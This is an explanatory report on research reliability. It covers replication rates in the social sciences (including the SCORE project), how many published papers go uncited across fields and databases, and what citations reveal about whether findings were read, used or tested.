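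Access to data probably matters too. The randomised trials in Sukhtankar's sample had fewer citations on average than the other papers, yet were more than twice as likely to have a replication. Sukhtankar suggests this is because funders of trials generally require researchers to share their data, and quotes an economist who could reanalyse several trials at once because the journals had put all the data online. Mueller-Langer and colleagues found that, among articles published since 2004, those under a mandatory data policy were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have a replication. The evidence isn't strong, though, because they found no clear effect over the whole period from 1974, and data or code was available for only 64% of the articles under such a policy.

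Researchers sometimes choose a paper to replicate for reasons that have little to do with doubts about its findings. Sukhtankar notes that economists who want to demonstrate a new statistical technique often seem to pick a recent paper from the *American Economic Review* that suits it.

Replicators favour prominent work, so the rates from leading journals overstate how often anyone checks an ordinary paper. The 70 papers that Berry and colleagues followed came from one of the most widely read economics journals, and even there most had no replication under the study's broad definition.

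### Unpublished attempts

Researchers also attempt replications that never reach a journal. In Sukhtankar's survey, counting working papers almost doubled the number of replicated papers. Graduate students in many economics programmes replicate published papers as coursework, and nobody collects the results. Hartmann and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of researchers said they had failed to replicate a finding at least once, far more than the published record suggests.

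Nobody knows how many such attempts there are, not even the people best placed to know. Berry and colleagues surveyed economists who had cited one of the 70 papers, mostly people who had replicated it, extended it or cited it repeatedly. Almost three quarters thought the paper had at least one published replication, and 78% thought somebody had tried to replicate it in a project never meant for publication. But their average confidence in these answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, was only 35 for published replications and 15 for the informal projects.

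The original authors were better informed about published work. Thirteen were confident about whether anyone had published a replication of their paper, and twelve of their answers matched what Berry and colleagues had found, counting extensions as well as replications.

Even many unpublished attempts might not change the overall picture much. If psychologists made nine unpublished attempts for every published direct replication, the replicated share would rise from 0.28% to at most 2.8%. It would probably rise by less, because many of the unpublished attempts would target the same popular findings. Mueller-Langer and colleagues point out, for instance, that teachers may well assign students papers to replicate that they consider especially well done.

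Unpublished replication attempts may also differ from the published ones. Only one of the published replications in Sukhtankar's survey fully confirmed the original, and Sukhtankar concludes that economics journals will hardly ever publish a simple confirmation. For a class in 2006, Sukhtankar and a fellow student at Harvard exactly reproduced the results of a well-known paper on the economic costs of conflict in the Basque Country. Sukhtankar mentioned this replication in a footnote eleven years later.

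## What tests find when they are made

When researchers retest published findings in psychology, economics and related fields, roughly half fail to replicate. The best evidence comes from projects that choose findings from a list by a fixed rule. Ordinary published replications are a worse guide, because replicators favour famous papers and journals seldom publish simple confirmations.

### The SCORE replications

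The largest of these projects is part of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). DARPA, a US defence research agency, funded SCORE to develop automated ways of judging research claims. Tyner and colleagues reported its replication results in *Nature* in April 2026. SCORE randomly sampled 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Research teams started replicating 198 and completed 164.

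The organisers cut the list from 3,900 papers to 1,500 by random selection, so feasibility played no part in that step. Each remaining paper then needed a team with the right expertise, equipment, time and money. 87% of the eligible papers never got one, but the teams that did start usually finished.

| Field | Eligible papers | Replications completed | Share completed | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
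| Psychology | 369 | 58 | 16% | 49% |
| Business | 294 | 36 | 12% | 47% |
| Economics | 255 | 24 | 9% | 43% |
| Sociology | 198 | 18 | 9% | 51% |
| Education | 172 | 13 | 8% | 63% |
| Political science | 212 | 15 | 7% | 52% |
| All | 1,500 | 164 | 11% | 49% |

A well-funded project with hundreds of researchers tested 164 of 1,500 eligible papers, about one in nine, even though teams used existing data for 66 of the 164. More effort would probably have raised the number. The organisers released the papers in two batches, and teams tested 139 of the first 600 but only 25 of the other 900. Both batches came from random samples, so the second was probably no harder to replicate.

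Untested papers may differ from tested ones. Tyner and colleagues say the main selection effect was whether a replication was feasible within the available time and budget, and that expensive studies could plausibly be more or less replicable than cheap ones.

A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49.3% of the papers replicated, with a margin of error from 44% to 55%. The teams tested several claims in some papers, and 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. Most of the failed replications found no significant effect, but for 24 claims the result was significant in the opposite direction. The differences between fields in the table could easily be due to chance.

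The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one variable that another accounts for, so the typical effect explained about 6% of the variation in the original studies and 1% in the replications.

### What counts as a successful replication

There are many ways to judge whether a finding replicated, and they often give different answers. Suppose a study of 100 people finds a correlation of 0.30, and a replication with 500 people finds 0.12. The replication is statistically significant, so it succeeds by the usual standard. But its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with its data, runs from 0.03 to 0.21. The original estimate is well outside that range, so the replication fails by a stricter standard.

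If the replication had found 0.08 instead, its result would not have been significant. But pooling the data from both studies would still give a significant result, and some researchers would count that as a successful replication.

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria for successful replication and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and replication results. This test is generous because the pooled result includes the original study, which was already positive. The lowest came from checking whether the original estimate fell within the replication's confidence interval. A replication can fail this test even when it finds a real effect, if that effect is smaller or larger than the original estimate.

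Alongi and colleagues cite a review that catalogued 50 ways of measuring replicability. They also object to reducing each comparison to a yes or a no, since two replications with almost identical results can get opposite verdicts if they fall on either side of the significance threshold. Still, statistical significance is a reasonable default for judging whether an effect exists at all. The people who ran the SCORE replications gave their own opinions of the results, which almost always agreed with the verdicts based on significance.

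### Older and newer results

SCORE's result was unsurprising after *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, which the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published in 2015. That project did more than any other to persuade psychologists that they had a replication crisis. The group repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the replications, and the replications' effects were on average half as large. Here too, the replication rate depended on the criterion. It was 39% in the replicators' own judgment and 68% when the original and new data were pooled.

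Laboratory biology has similar problems. Alongi and colleagues describe a 2021 project in preclinical cancer research, in which the median effect size in the replications was 85% smaller than in the original experiments. Of 97 positive effects, 40% replicated, compared with 80% of 15 null results. Experimental economics did better, with 61 to 83% of 18 studies replicating, depending on the criterion.

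Recent psychology papers may be more reliable. The Transparent Replications project has been repeating studies from randomly selected recent papers in top psychology journals. *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* (Clearer Thinking, updated May 2026) reports that ten of the project's first twelve replications wholly or mostly succeeded. Psychologists surveyed beforehand had expected 55% to succeed.

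With only twelve papers, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. But if it were 50%, ten or more successes would happen only about 2% of the time. This is decent evidence of improvement, at least in journals that now expect authors to share their data and materials. It is less clear that the papers contain fewer mistakes. Clearer Thinking found errors or imprecise reporting in eight of the twelve, including miscalculated variables and incorrect statistical tests, and considered three cases serious.

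### Rechecking the original data

SCORE also ran two companion studies that used the original data. Miske and colleagues could get data from authors for only about a quarter of 600 papers. They rebuilt some other datasets from public sources and tested 143 papers in all. The reported numbers came out exactly the same in 53.6% of them, and at least approximately the same in 73.5%. About 88% of papers reproduced at least approximately when authors had shared both data and code, compared with 73% when they had shared only data and 38% when analysts had to rebuild the dataset themselves.

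Some of those failures may therefore be due to vague descriptions of the method rather than wrong results. The project confirmed the numbers, at least approximately, in only 105 of the 600 papers it set out to check.

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026), at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 studies. They tested one claim per study, using whatever method they thought best. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

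All the analysts upheld the original claim in only 34 of the 100 studies, although a majority did so in 80. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data, which can usually be analyzed in more ways. Aczel and colleagues excluded studies whose results they couldn't first reproduce, so the full literature may be less robust than this sample.

*Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) reports the Institute for Replication's reanalysis of 110 papers published in 2022 and 2023 in 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. The analysts reproduced the published results in 85% of cases. When they changed the analysis in ways they considered reasonable, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of its original size.

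Brodeur and colleagues say this may be an upper bound, because few journals have such strict policies and the teams mostly picked their own papers from short lists. More experienced teams also found the results less robust, which suggests that the others missed problems.

About a quarter of the papers had coding errors. Some were minor, but some authors had duplicated large numbers of observations or mislabelled who had received the treatment. Most of the papers' findings still held up in some form, and only three papers lost every significant result.

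*The Robustness Reproducibility of the American Economic Review*, a smaller study of economics by Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues, was less encouraging. It reanalysed 17 papers from that journal and found that on average 46% of the robustness tests were significant. The average was 51% in a revised version, for which outside experts had reviewed the tests, and the share ranged from 0% to 93% across papers, according to the abstract reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2025).

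### Why a failed replication may not mean an error

A replication can fail even if the original researchers did nothing wrong, because published effects tend to be too large. Suppose many laboratories study the same small but real effect with too few participants. By luck, some overestimate it and others underestimate it. Only the overestimates reach statistical significance, and journals mostly publish significant results, so anyone who repeats a published study should expect a smaller effect. SCORE replicated only positive findings, so some shrinkage in effect size was inevitable.

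A replication can easily be too small, because true effects are often smaller than the original study reported. The SCORE replications had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but their chance of detecting a smaller one was lower. With 545 participants, the median for SCORE's replications, a true correlation of 0.25 would almost certainly produce a significant result, but a true correlation of 0.10 would do so only about 65% of the time.

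A replication is less likely to succeed when it is no larger than the original study. If a finding only just reached significance, with a p-value of 0.05, and its estimate was exactly right, a second study of the same size has a 50% chance of reaching significance, because its estimate is equally likely to land above or below the threshold. If the original was an overestimate, the chance is lower. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimates that findings with a p-value of 0.05 have a 25% chance of reaching significance again in a same-sized study in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% for social science experiments in *Nature* and *Science*. The paper's method uses only the statistics in the original papers, and it predicted the outcomes of real replications about as well as markets in which academics bet on them.

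Whether a failed replication probably means a false finding depends heavily on the field, and a large replication is much stronger evidence than a small one. These low rates therefore don't mean that 75 to 90% of such findings are false. Vu and Faridani also estimated how often the true effect is close to zero, meaning so small that a study of the original size would have less than a 5% chance of detecting it. In experimental economics, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 16% chance of this. A failed replication of the same size raises the chance only to 21%, and a successful one lowers it to 2%. In the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, the chance is 76% before any replication and 82% after a failed one.

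Replications can also fail because something about the study has changed. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (Buzbas and Devezer, 2026) discusses a 1994 experiment in which American students who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for a pro-American essay. Seventeen laboratories repeated it in 2016 and 2017, and only one succeeded. Some ran it on computers instead of paper, and several used different essays. These changes might have weakened a real effect, but only seven of the 17 laboratories found any difference in the predicted direction, about as many as chance would produce if there were no effect.

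### What an average replication rate can tell us

Buzbas and Devezer object more broadly that average replication rates lack a stable scientific meaning. If half of all replications fail, half of the findings might replicate every time and the rest never, or every finding might replicate half the time, depending on the laboratory and the participants. Most projects try each finding once and record only success or failure, so their results would look the same in both cases.

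They also argue that large projects may contain less information than they seem to. If the outcomes of m replications are correlated with each other to a degree ρ, they are worth only as much as this many independent ones:

effective number = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between replication outcomes (ρ) is 0.1, SCORE's 274 replications give about as much information as ten independent ones. An average based on ten could easily be wrong by 30 percentage points.

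This is a good reason not to read 49% as the chance that any particular finding is sound, but it matters less for estimating how many findings in a large group would fail. The calculation above assumes that all 274 replications share one underlying success rate, which Buzbas and Devezer say isn't true of real projects. In the model they consider more realistic, each replication has its own rate, and 274 replications count as 274. The average is then a reasonable forecast for similar findings tested in similar ways, though it doesn't show which ones will fail.

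### An estimate of untested failures

This rough estimate applies SCORE's failure rate to positive findings in similar journals that nobody has tried to replicate.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Positive findings | 1,000 | starting point |
| Findings nobody has tried to replicate | 990 | assumed, from the low replicated shares estimated for psychology |
| Share that would fail a replication | 45% | measured by SCORE, for individual claims |
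| Untested findings that would fail | about 445 | calculated |

The estimate depends little on the assumption about how many findings have been tested. If researchers had tried to replicate 70 of the 1,000 instead of ten, it would be about 420. The criterion for success matters far more. Using the most lenient and the strictest of SCORE's 13 criteria gives a range from about 250 to 700. The estimate could also be too high for recent psychology papers, if the early results from Transparent Replications hold up.

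Probably fewer than 445 of the 990 untested findings are false. If SCORE's replications detected real effects 90% of the time and wrongly confirmed nonexistent ones 2.5% of the time, its 55% success rate implies that about 400 of the untested findings are false. If the replications detected real effects only 65% of the time, the number falls to about 160.

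## How many papers are never cited

Most published papers receive at least one citation. In the Web of Science citation database, fewer than 10% of recent papers have none. Using other databases and counting rules, researchers have reported uncited shares ranging from 0.17% to 66%.

Replications almost always cite the papers they retest, so the share of papers that are cited sets an upper limit, but a loose one, on the share that have been retested in print. If 90% of psychology papers are cited and 1 to 7% are replicated in some form, the great majority of cited papers have never been replicated.

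### What the number depends on

The uncited share is the percentage of papers with no citations in a given database after a given number of years. A figure is meaningful only if the database, the types of document counted and the time window are stated.

Harzing (2025), in *Myth busted*, shows how much these choices matter in a single field. The Web of Science listed just over 4,000 management articles from 2020, and 134 of them (3.3%) had no citations by September 2025. Leaving out articles shorter than five pages lowered the share to 2.9%, and also leaving out journals from countries where English isn't the main language lowered it to 1.1%. Most of the remaining uncited articles had citations in Google Scholar, which covers many more kinds of document, and counting those lowered the share to 0.17%. Each step is defensible, but the last figure covers only the articles that were most likely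 to be cited.

The time window can matter even more. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, reports that 128 of the 147 papers from 2025 (87%) had no Google Scholar citations as of May 2026, compared with about 12% of papers at least three years old.

A short window also explains one of the higher recent estimates. Dorta-González, Suárez-Vega and Dorta-González (2020), in *Open Access effect on uncitedness*, found that journals in Scopus, another large database, had an average uncited rate of 49% about two years after publication. They counted only citations made in 2018 to papers from 2015 to 2017, so a 2015 paper with ten citations in 2016 and none in 2018 counted as uncited. They also averaged across 316 disciplines, which gives a small humanities field as much weight as a large medical one.

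### Where "half of papers go uncited" came from

In December 1990 David Hamilton, a journalist at *Science*, reported that 55% of papers published between 1981 and 1985 had no citations within five years of publication. The figure came from David Pendlebury, an analyst at the Institute for Scientific Information, whose database later became the Web of Science. Hamilton asked whether more than half of the scientific literature was "essentially worthless". A second article, a month later, gave separate uncited rates for papers from 1984, including 99.9% for theatre. *Newsweek* took the two reports to mean that nearly half of American scientific work was basically worthless.

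Pendlebury wrote to *Science* to correct this. The numbers were accurate, but they covered everything that the journals had printed, including letters, editorials, obituaries and meeting abstracts. Counting only articles gave much lower figures for the sciences and social sciences:

| Field | Uncited, all items | Letters, editorials and other minor items | Uncited, articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
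| Sciences | 47.4% | 27% of items | 22.4% |
| Social sciences | 74.7% | 48% of items | 48.0% |
| Arts and humanities | 98.0% | 69% of items | 93.1% |

The minor items account for most of the difference. If none of them were cited, including them would raise the uncited share for the sciences from 22.4% to about 43%, not far from Hamilton's 47.4%. The humanities figure hardly changes, but it covers only journals, and Pendlebury pointed out that humanities scholars rely much more on books.

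People were still repeating Hamilton's numbers after Pendlebury's letter corrected them, so Garfield (1998) reprinted much of the letter in *I Had a Dream ... about Uncitedness*. By September 2025, Hamilton's two articles had 365 citations in the Web of Science, and Pendlebury's letter had 72. Harzing read 20 recent articles that cited Hamilton and judged that half would leave readers thinking that most research goes uncited.

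### Later estimates

*Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière, 2023) found that the share of Web of Science articles still uncited ten years after publication fell from 34% for those published in 1980 to 11% for those published in 2010. These figures exclude authors' citations of their own work.

The figure of under 10% comes from a 2017 feature in *Nature* by Richard Van Noorden, which *Discover* summarised. Van Noorden also reported that 20% of papers from 1980 still had no citations. That is well below the 34% that Kozlowski and colleagues found, probably because the papers had 37 years to be cited instead of ten, and because self-citations counted.

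The share of papers that go uncited varies widely by field. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2008) reports that among papers from 2002, 12% in medicine, 27% in the natural sciences and engineering, and 32% in the social sciences were uncited after five years. Harzing gives the same study's figure for the humanities as 82%. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (Frachtenberg, 2023) quotes lower estimates of 4% for biomedicine, 8% for chemistry and 11% for physics, but without a time window, so they are hard to compare with the others.

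In *Zero Impact*, the largest study to separate fields and document types, Nicolaisen and Frandsen (2019) searched Scopus in December 2018 for documents published from 1996 to 2015 in seven subject areas. Of the 29.5 million they found, 7.5 million (25%) had no citations. They counted a document once for each area it belonged to.

| Subject area | Articles | Reviews | Conference papers | Letters | All types |
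|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and astronomy | 11% | 12% | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| Mathematics | 16% | 14% | 35% | 57% | 22% |
| Computer science | 16% | 22% | 33% | 57% | 27% |
| Medicine | 18% | 18% | 36% | 44% | 23% |
| Engineering | 20% | 32% | 40% | 63% | 30% |
| Social sciences | 22% | 31% | 44% | 82% | 29% |
| Arts and humanities | 33% | 44% | 29% | 79% | 38% |

Some of these gaps exist because fields use the same label for different kinds of paper. A letter in physics may announce a new result, while one in the social sciences is more likely to be a reply to somebody else's article. In some fields a conference paper is the final report, and in others it is a draft of a later article, which then gets the citations. Nicolaisen and Frandsen suggest this is one reason half of physics conference papers are uncited.

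Some of the difference is also because papers in some fields take longer to be cited. Among articles from 1996 to 2000, which had at least 18 years to be cited, the humanities and social sciences ranked in the middle of the seven areas instead of at the bottom.

Within a field, papers from prominent venues are also less likely to go uncited. Frachtenberg followed 2,088 papers from 50 computer systems conferences and found that only 1.5% were uncited in Google Scholar after five years. An earlier estimate for all of computer science was 44.8%.

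### Why broader databases give higher figures

The highest recent figure is from Alperin, Portenoy and colleagues (2024), who found in *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* that 66% of the 168 million works from 2000 to 2022 in OpenAlex had no citations. OpenAlex is a free database meant to include nearly everything scholars produce. By its own count, it holds 263 million works, compared with about 97 million in Scopus and 92 million in the core Web of Science.

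The two thirds with no recorded citations may include works that other scholars did cite. A database can record a citation only if it has the citing work's reference list, and OpenAlex had no references for 67% of the works. Some of these have none, but Alperin and colleagues suspect that in most cases the reference list wasn't available to process. If a database lacked the reference lists of half of all citing works, a paper with two citations would have a one in four chance of appearing to have none.

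OpenAlex also uses "article" as a default label for works it can't classify, so a count restricted to articles still includes some works that aren't research. Works from 2022 had only about a year to be cited before the count.

*Research Explosion* (2023), which covers 20 fields, gives a much lower estimate. It reports that 29% of papers had no citations after five years, and that the share ranged from 17% in biology to 62% in art.

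The narrower databases, the Web of Science and Scopus, have the opposite bias because they select the journals they cover. Papers in obscure journals are less likely to be included and less likely to be cited. A reasonable estimate is that about 10% of original research papers in established journals are still uncited after a decade. The share for everything scholars publish is surely higher, but missing references make it impossible to say by how much.

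### How much is chance

Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2008), in *Modeling a Century of Citation Distributions*, explain most of the long-term decline with a model that ignores the content of papers entirely. All the papers published in a year compete for the references that authors write up to two years later. A small, constant fraction of those references goes to recent papers at random, which gives:

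uncited share after two years = e^(−β × R ÷ N)

N is the number of papers published that year, R is the number of references available, and β is the fraction of those references that matter, about 0.014 in the natural sciences and engineering. Half of the papers stay uncited if there are 50 references for every paper, and a quarter stay uncited if there are 100.

The formula fits the data well for most of the twentieth century, including the rise in uncited papers around the two world wars, when scientists published less and so wrote fewer references. Between 1980 and 2004 the average number of references per article almost doubled. Longer reference lists can therefore lower the uncited share, even if nobody reads more papers or reads them more carefully.

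Some papers would stay uncited by chance even if all were equally good. If every paper has the same expected number of citations, m, and citations arrive independently, the number each paper gets follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events. The share of papers with no citations is then e^(−m), which is 13.5% for an average of two citations and 0.7% for an average of five.

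In reality, papers have very different prospects. Statisticians often describe this with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with a shape parameter k. When k is small, most papers can expect few citations and a handful can expect a great many. The uncited share becomes:

uncited share = (1 + m ÷ k)^(−k)

With an average of five citations and k = 0.5, the uncited share is 11^(−0.5), or about 30%. Two fields with the same average can therefore have very different uncited shares if their values of k differ.

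*Uncited papers are not unread* (Golosovsky, 2020) refined this kind of model and tested it on physics, economics and mathematics papers from 1984. Authors find some papers directly, by searching or reading, and others through the reference lists of papers they already have. An uncited paper is in no reference lists, so its first citation must come from an author who found it directly. If D is the average number of these direct citations per paper, the uncited share is roughly 1 ÷ (1 + D).

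After 25 to 28 years, 7.1% of the physics papers, 14% of the economics papers and 26% of the mathematics papers were still uncited. The model reproduced these shares fairly well. Golosovsky estimated that a typical mathematics paper cited only 3.6 other papers that the database could match, compared with 18 in physics, partly because mathematicians cite many books. The higher uncited share in mathematics therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its papers were worse.

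Golosovsky concludes that uncited papers are a normal part of science and are "not unread". The first claim is well supported, but the second doesn't follow from the model, which contains no data on reading. Golosovsky and Larivière returned to the subject in *Uncited papers are not useless* (2021).

In the model, uncited papers are mostly ones with poor prospects from the start, not ordinary papers that had bad luck. In the example with an average of five citations and k = 0.5, the papers that end up with none could expect only 0.45 citations on average. The model can't show whether this was because they were weak, specialised or hard to find.

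### Citations by the authors themselves

Authors often cite their own earlier work, and one such citation is enough for a paper to count as cited. Kozlowski and colleagues found that excluding self-citations raised the uncited share substantially. Harzing quotes a 2019 article that credits Van Noorden with the figure that 15% of recent papers have no citations except from their own authors. If this figure covers the same papers as the estimate that under 10% have no citations at all, then at least 5% have only self-citations.

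Studies differ in which self-citations they exclude. Larivière and colleagues left out only citations by a paper's first author, so citations by co-authors still counted. This matters more for papers with few citations, because self-citations made up a larger share of their total in Frachtenberg's sample. The share was also larger in the first year or so after publication.

### Papers first cited after decades

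An uncited paper can get its first citation much later. Citation researchers use the term "sleeping beauties" for papers that go unnoticed for years and then become popular. Nicolaisen and Frandsen describe a study of demography journals in which an uncited article's chance of getting its first citation did not decline over time.

In Golosovsky's data, the uncited share was still falling after 25 years. According to the model's fitted values, fading interest alone would cut a paper's yearly rate of direct citations about fiftyfold between its third and 25th years. But the literature grows and reference lists get longer, so the actual drop is only about twentyfold in physics and sevenfold in mathematics. Old papers therefore still have a small chance of a first citation.

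### Uncited papers are not necessarily unread

A popular saying holds that half of all papers are read only by their authors, reviewers and editors. Harzing traces it to a 2007 *Physics World* article on citation analysis by Lokman Meho, which opened with that claim and the claim that 90% of papers are never cited. When Dahlia Remler, a professor, asked for the source, Meho replied that the magazine's editor had written the opening paragraph. Meho believed the editor had heard both numbers at a lecture in the UK. Nobody has identified the lecturer or any data behind the numbers.

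The share of papers that nobody reads is hard to measure, but download counts make 50% look implausible, at least for established journals. Harzing says a quick check of any decent journal will show that most articles get dozens or hundreds of views within a week of appearing online. This is an informal observation, and people who open an article may not read it.

There is better evidence that readership and citations are only loosely related. *A mathematical theory of citing* mentions a 2005 study of arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, which found a correlation of 0.45 between how often people read a paper and how often they cited it. Differences in readership therefore explained about 20% of the variation in citations. In an extreme example, six of the ten most-read pieces that Hamilton wrote for *Science* had no citations, and neither of the articles on uncited papers made the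 top ten.

Some readers also use a paper without citing it. Over 11,000 articles mention Publish or Perish, Harzing's software for analysing citations, but only about 2,000 include it in their reference lists. Laboratories follow published protocols without citing them, and practitioners who read research seldom write papers that could cite it.

A paper can go uncited because it settled a question. In 2003 the chemist Niklaas Buurma and colleagues showed that a difficult type of experiment, which keeps the volume of a solvent constant during a reaction, couldn't teach chemists anything new. That gave other chemists a good reason to drop the subject. *Discover* quotes Buurma's remark to *Nature* about being "quite proud of this as a fully uncitable paper".

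## Whether a citation shows that a finding was read, used or tested

Most papers are cited at least once, but a citation is weak evidence that anyone checked the finding. Authors sometimes cite papers they haven't read, and about one in six citations in medicine misstates its source. In a large survey, authors said just over half of their references had little or no influence on their work. Few citations come from papers that report a new test of the finding, and after a finding fails to replicate, researchers keep citing the original paper at much the same rate as before.

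### Copied misprints

The best-known estimate, from *Read before you cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003), is that only about 20% of authors read the papers they cite. It is based on misprints, such as wrong page numbers, in references to a famous physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of that paper's 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. Simkin and Roychowdhury inferred that most of the authors whose references contained misprints had copied the reference from another paper's list.

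The simplest estimate generously assumes that the 45 authors who each introduced a new misprint had read the original paper. It counts the other 151, who repeated an earlier one, as non-readers, so the share of readers is 45 ÷ 196, or 23%.

That covers only authors whose references contain a misprint. To extend it to everyone else, Simkin and Roychowdhury assume that authors copy misprinted and correct references equally often. Each new misprint led to an average of 151 ÷ 45, or about 3.4, copies. If each reference taken from the original also led to about 3.4 copies, then one reference in 4.4 came from the original, which is again 23%. A small correction is needed because people who copy a reference sometimes add a new misprint, which hides the copying:

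share who read = (D ÷ T) × (N − T) ÷ (N − D)

With N = 4,300 citations, T = 196 misprints and D = 45 different misprints, the result is 22%. Another version, which allows for the time that misprints take to spread, gives 17%.

An author who copies a reference may still have read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. But in *An introduction to the theory of citing* (2006) they concede that they can't rigorously prove the link between copying and not reading. They also define a reader loosely, as anyone who took the reference from the original or a reliable database. Their method therefore measures where authors got their references, which is only indirectly related to what they read.

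The estimate could be too low for other reasons. An author who read the paper once, mistyped the reference and reused it in ten later papers would count as one reader and ten non-readers. Some authors may also have made the same misprint independently. Simkin and Roychowdhury put the chance of this at 1 in 10,000 for a four-digit page number with one wrong digit, but there are only 36 ways to get one digit wrong. Coincidence could explain some of the rarer repeats, but it is unlikely to explain 78 identical misprints unless that slip is unusually easy to make.

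The 20% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of reading, although the misprints are good evidence that copying is common. *Measuring academic influence* (Zhu, Turney and colleagues, 2015) describes a clearer case, in which more than 300 papers cite a nonexistent article attributed to the computer scientist Gerard Salton. Somebody had mixed up the references to two real papers, so none of the later authors can have read the article they cited.

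Copying can also help make a paper famous. Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled scientists who pick three papers at random, cite them, and copy about a quarter of the references in each. For a set of 24,000 physics papers, the model predicts that about 40 will get more than 500 citations, and 44 actually got 500 or more. The fit shows that a paper could collect hundreds of citations without hundreds of people independently deciding that it was good. It doesn't show that physicists choose papers at random, because Simkin and Roychowdhury chose the model's settings to match the data.

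### How often papers misstate their sources

Researchers can also compare what a paper claims about a source with the source itself. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 such studies, covering about 32,000 citations. They found that 16.9% of the citations were wrong in some way and 8.0% were seriously wrong, usually because the source didn't support the claim at all.

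One of the earliest studies gives examples of both kinds of error. An author stated that short-term memory is intact in people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited work that never mentioned the disorder. A smaller error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also count it as an error to cite a review article for a result the review took from elsewhere.

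Medical authors haven't become more accurate since the 1980s. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), found an error rate of 25.4%, but the newer estimate is lower because the method changed. Many studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, although a paper often cites the same reference several times. The newer analysis estimates how many citations those studies covered, and the same adjustment lowers the 2015 figure to 17.0%. The newer estimate may be too low, since studies that didn't need the adjustment found an average error rate of 21.5%. Results also vary so much that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

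Estimates for other fields are in the same range. Bao and Teplitskiy (2023), in *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?*, mention a study in which 9.5% of psychology citations completely mischaracterised the source. *Beware 'persuasive communication devices' when writing and reading scientific articles* reports that in leading general science journals, about a quarter of cited articles don't fully support the statement they are cited for.

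A seriously wrong citation is strong evidence that the citing author did not check the finding, but a correct one is much weaker evidence that they did, because the abstract or another paper's summary is often enough to describe a result accurately. Even an author who reads the whole paper usually has to trust its data.

### How much a reference influenced the work

For *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who had published papers in 2015 how much two of their references had influenced their research choices. In total, 9,380 researchers rated 17,154 references on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant that the paper would have been very similar without the reference, 2 meant that the reference had led to something like an extra sentence in the discussion, and 5 meant that it had motivated the entire project. The researchers gave 54% of the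 references a 1 or a 2.

Highly cited papers had more influence per citation. The chance that a reference had a major influence (a score of 4 or 5) was 6.2% if it had one citation, 15.6% if it had 1,000 and 20.6% if it had 10,000. These estimates compare references rated by the same author, so they aren't affected by some authors giving higher scores than others. If they are right, a paper with 1,000 citations has had a major influence on roughly 150 later papers, while a paper with one citation has probably not had a major influence on the paper that cited it.

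It also matters when an author finds a reference. Authors had found about 58% of their references before the project began or early in the work. On five-point scales, they rated references found while drafting the paper about one point lower than those found before the project, both for how well they knew them and for their influence. Someone who adds a reference after finishing the experiments has little chance to discover that the cited finding is wrong.

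Authors may not accurately judge what influenced their work, though few people are in a better position to know. Zhu and colleagues point out that authors might exaggerate the influence of a respected paper or not want to admit the influence of a rival.

Citing papers that didn't influence one's work isn't necessarily bad for science. In a simulation by Bao and Teplitskiy, researchers cite the best papers they have read, then fill the rest of their reference lists with papers that support their argument. These extra citations spread attention beyond a few elite papers and make citation counts a better guide to quality. But they don't mean that more findings get checked, because the simulated researchers can cite a paper for support without having read it.

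A finding can have a major influence on research that doesn't check it. For example, it can inspire a project whose result would be the same if the finding were false.

### Why a supporting citation is seldom a new test

Some researchers and companies sort citations by whether they support the earlier work, dispute it or just mention it. The results depend heavily on the field and the definitions. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) used a tool from the company scite to classify citations of economics papers that had attracted published criticism. The tool labelled 93.8% as mentioning, 4.4% as supporting and 0.7% as contrasting. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify citations at leading conferences on language processing, and found 60% mentioning, 21% supporting and 19% contrasting.

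Liu and colleagues count a citation as contrasting if the cited work is a competing method that the new paper improves on. Computer science papers routinely compare a new method with older ones, so the fifth of their citations classed as contrasting are not all refutations. In an older classification of references in high-energy physics, described by Zhu and colleagues, 14% indicated that the source was wrong and 40% were perfunctory.

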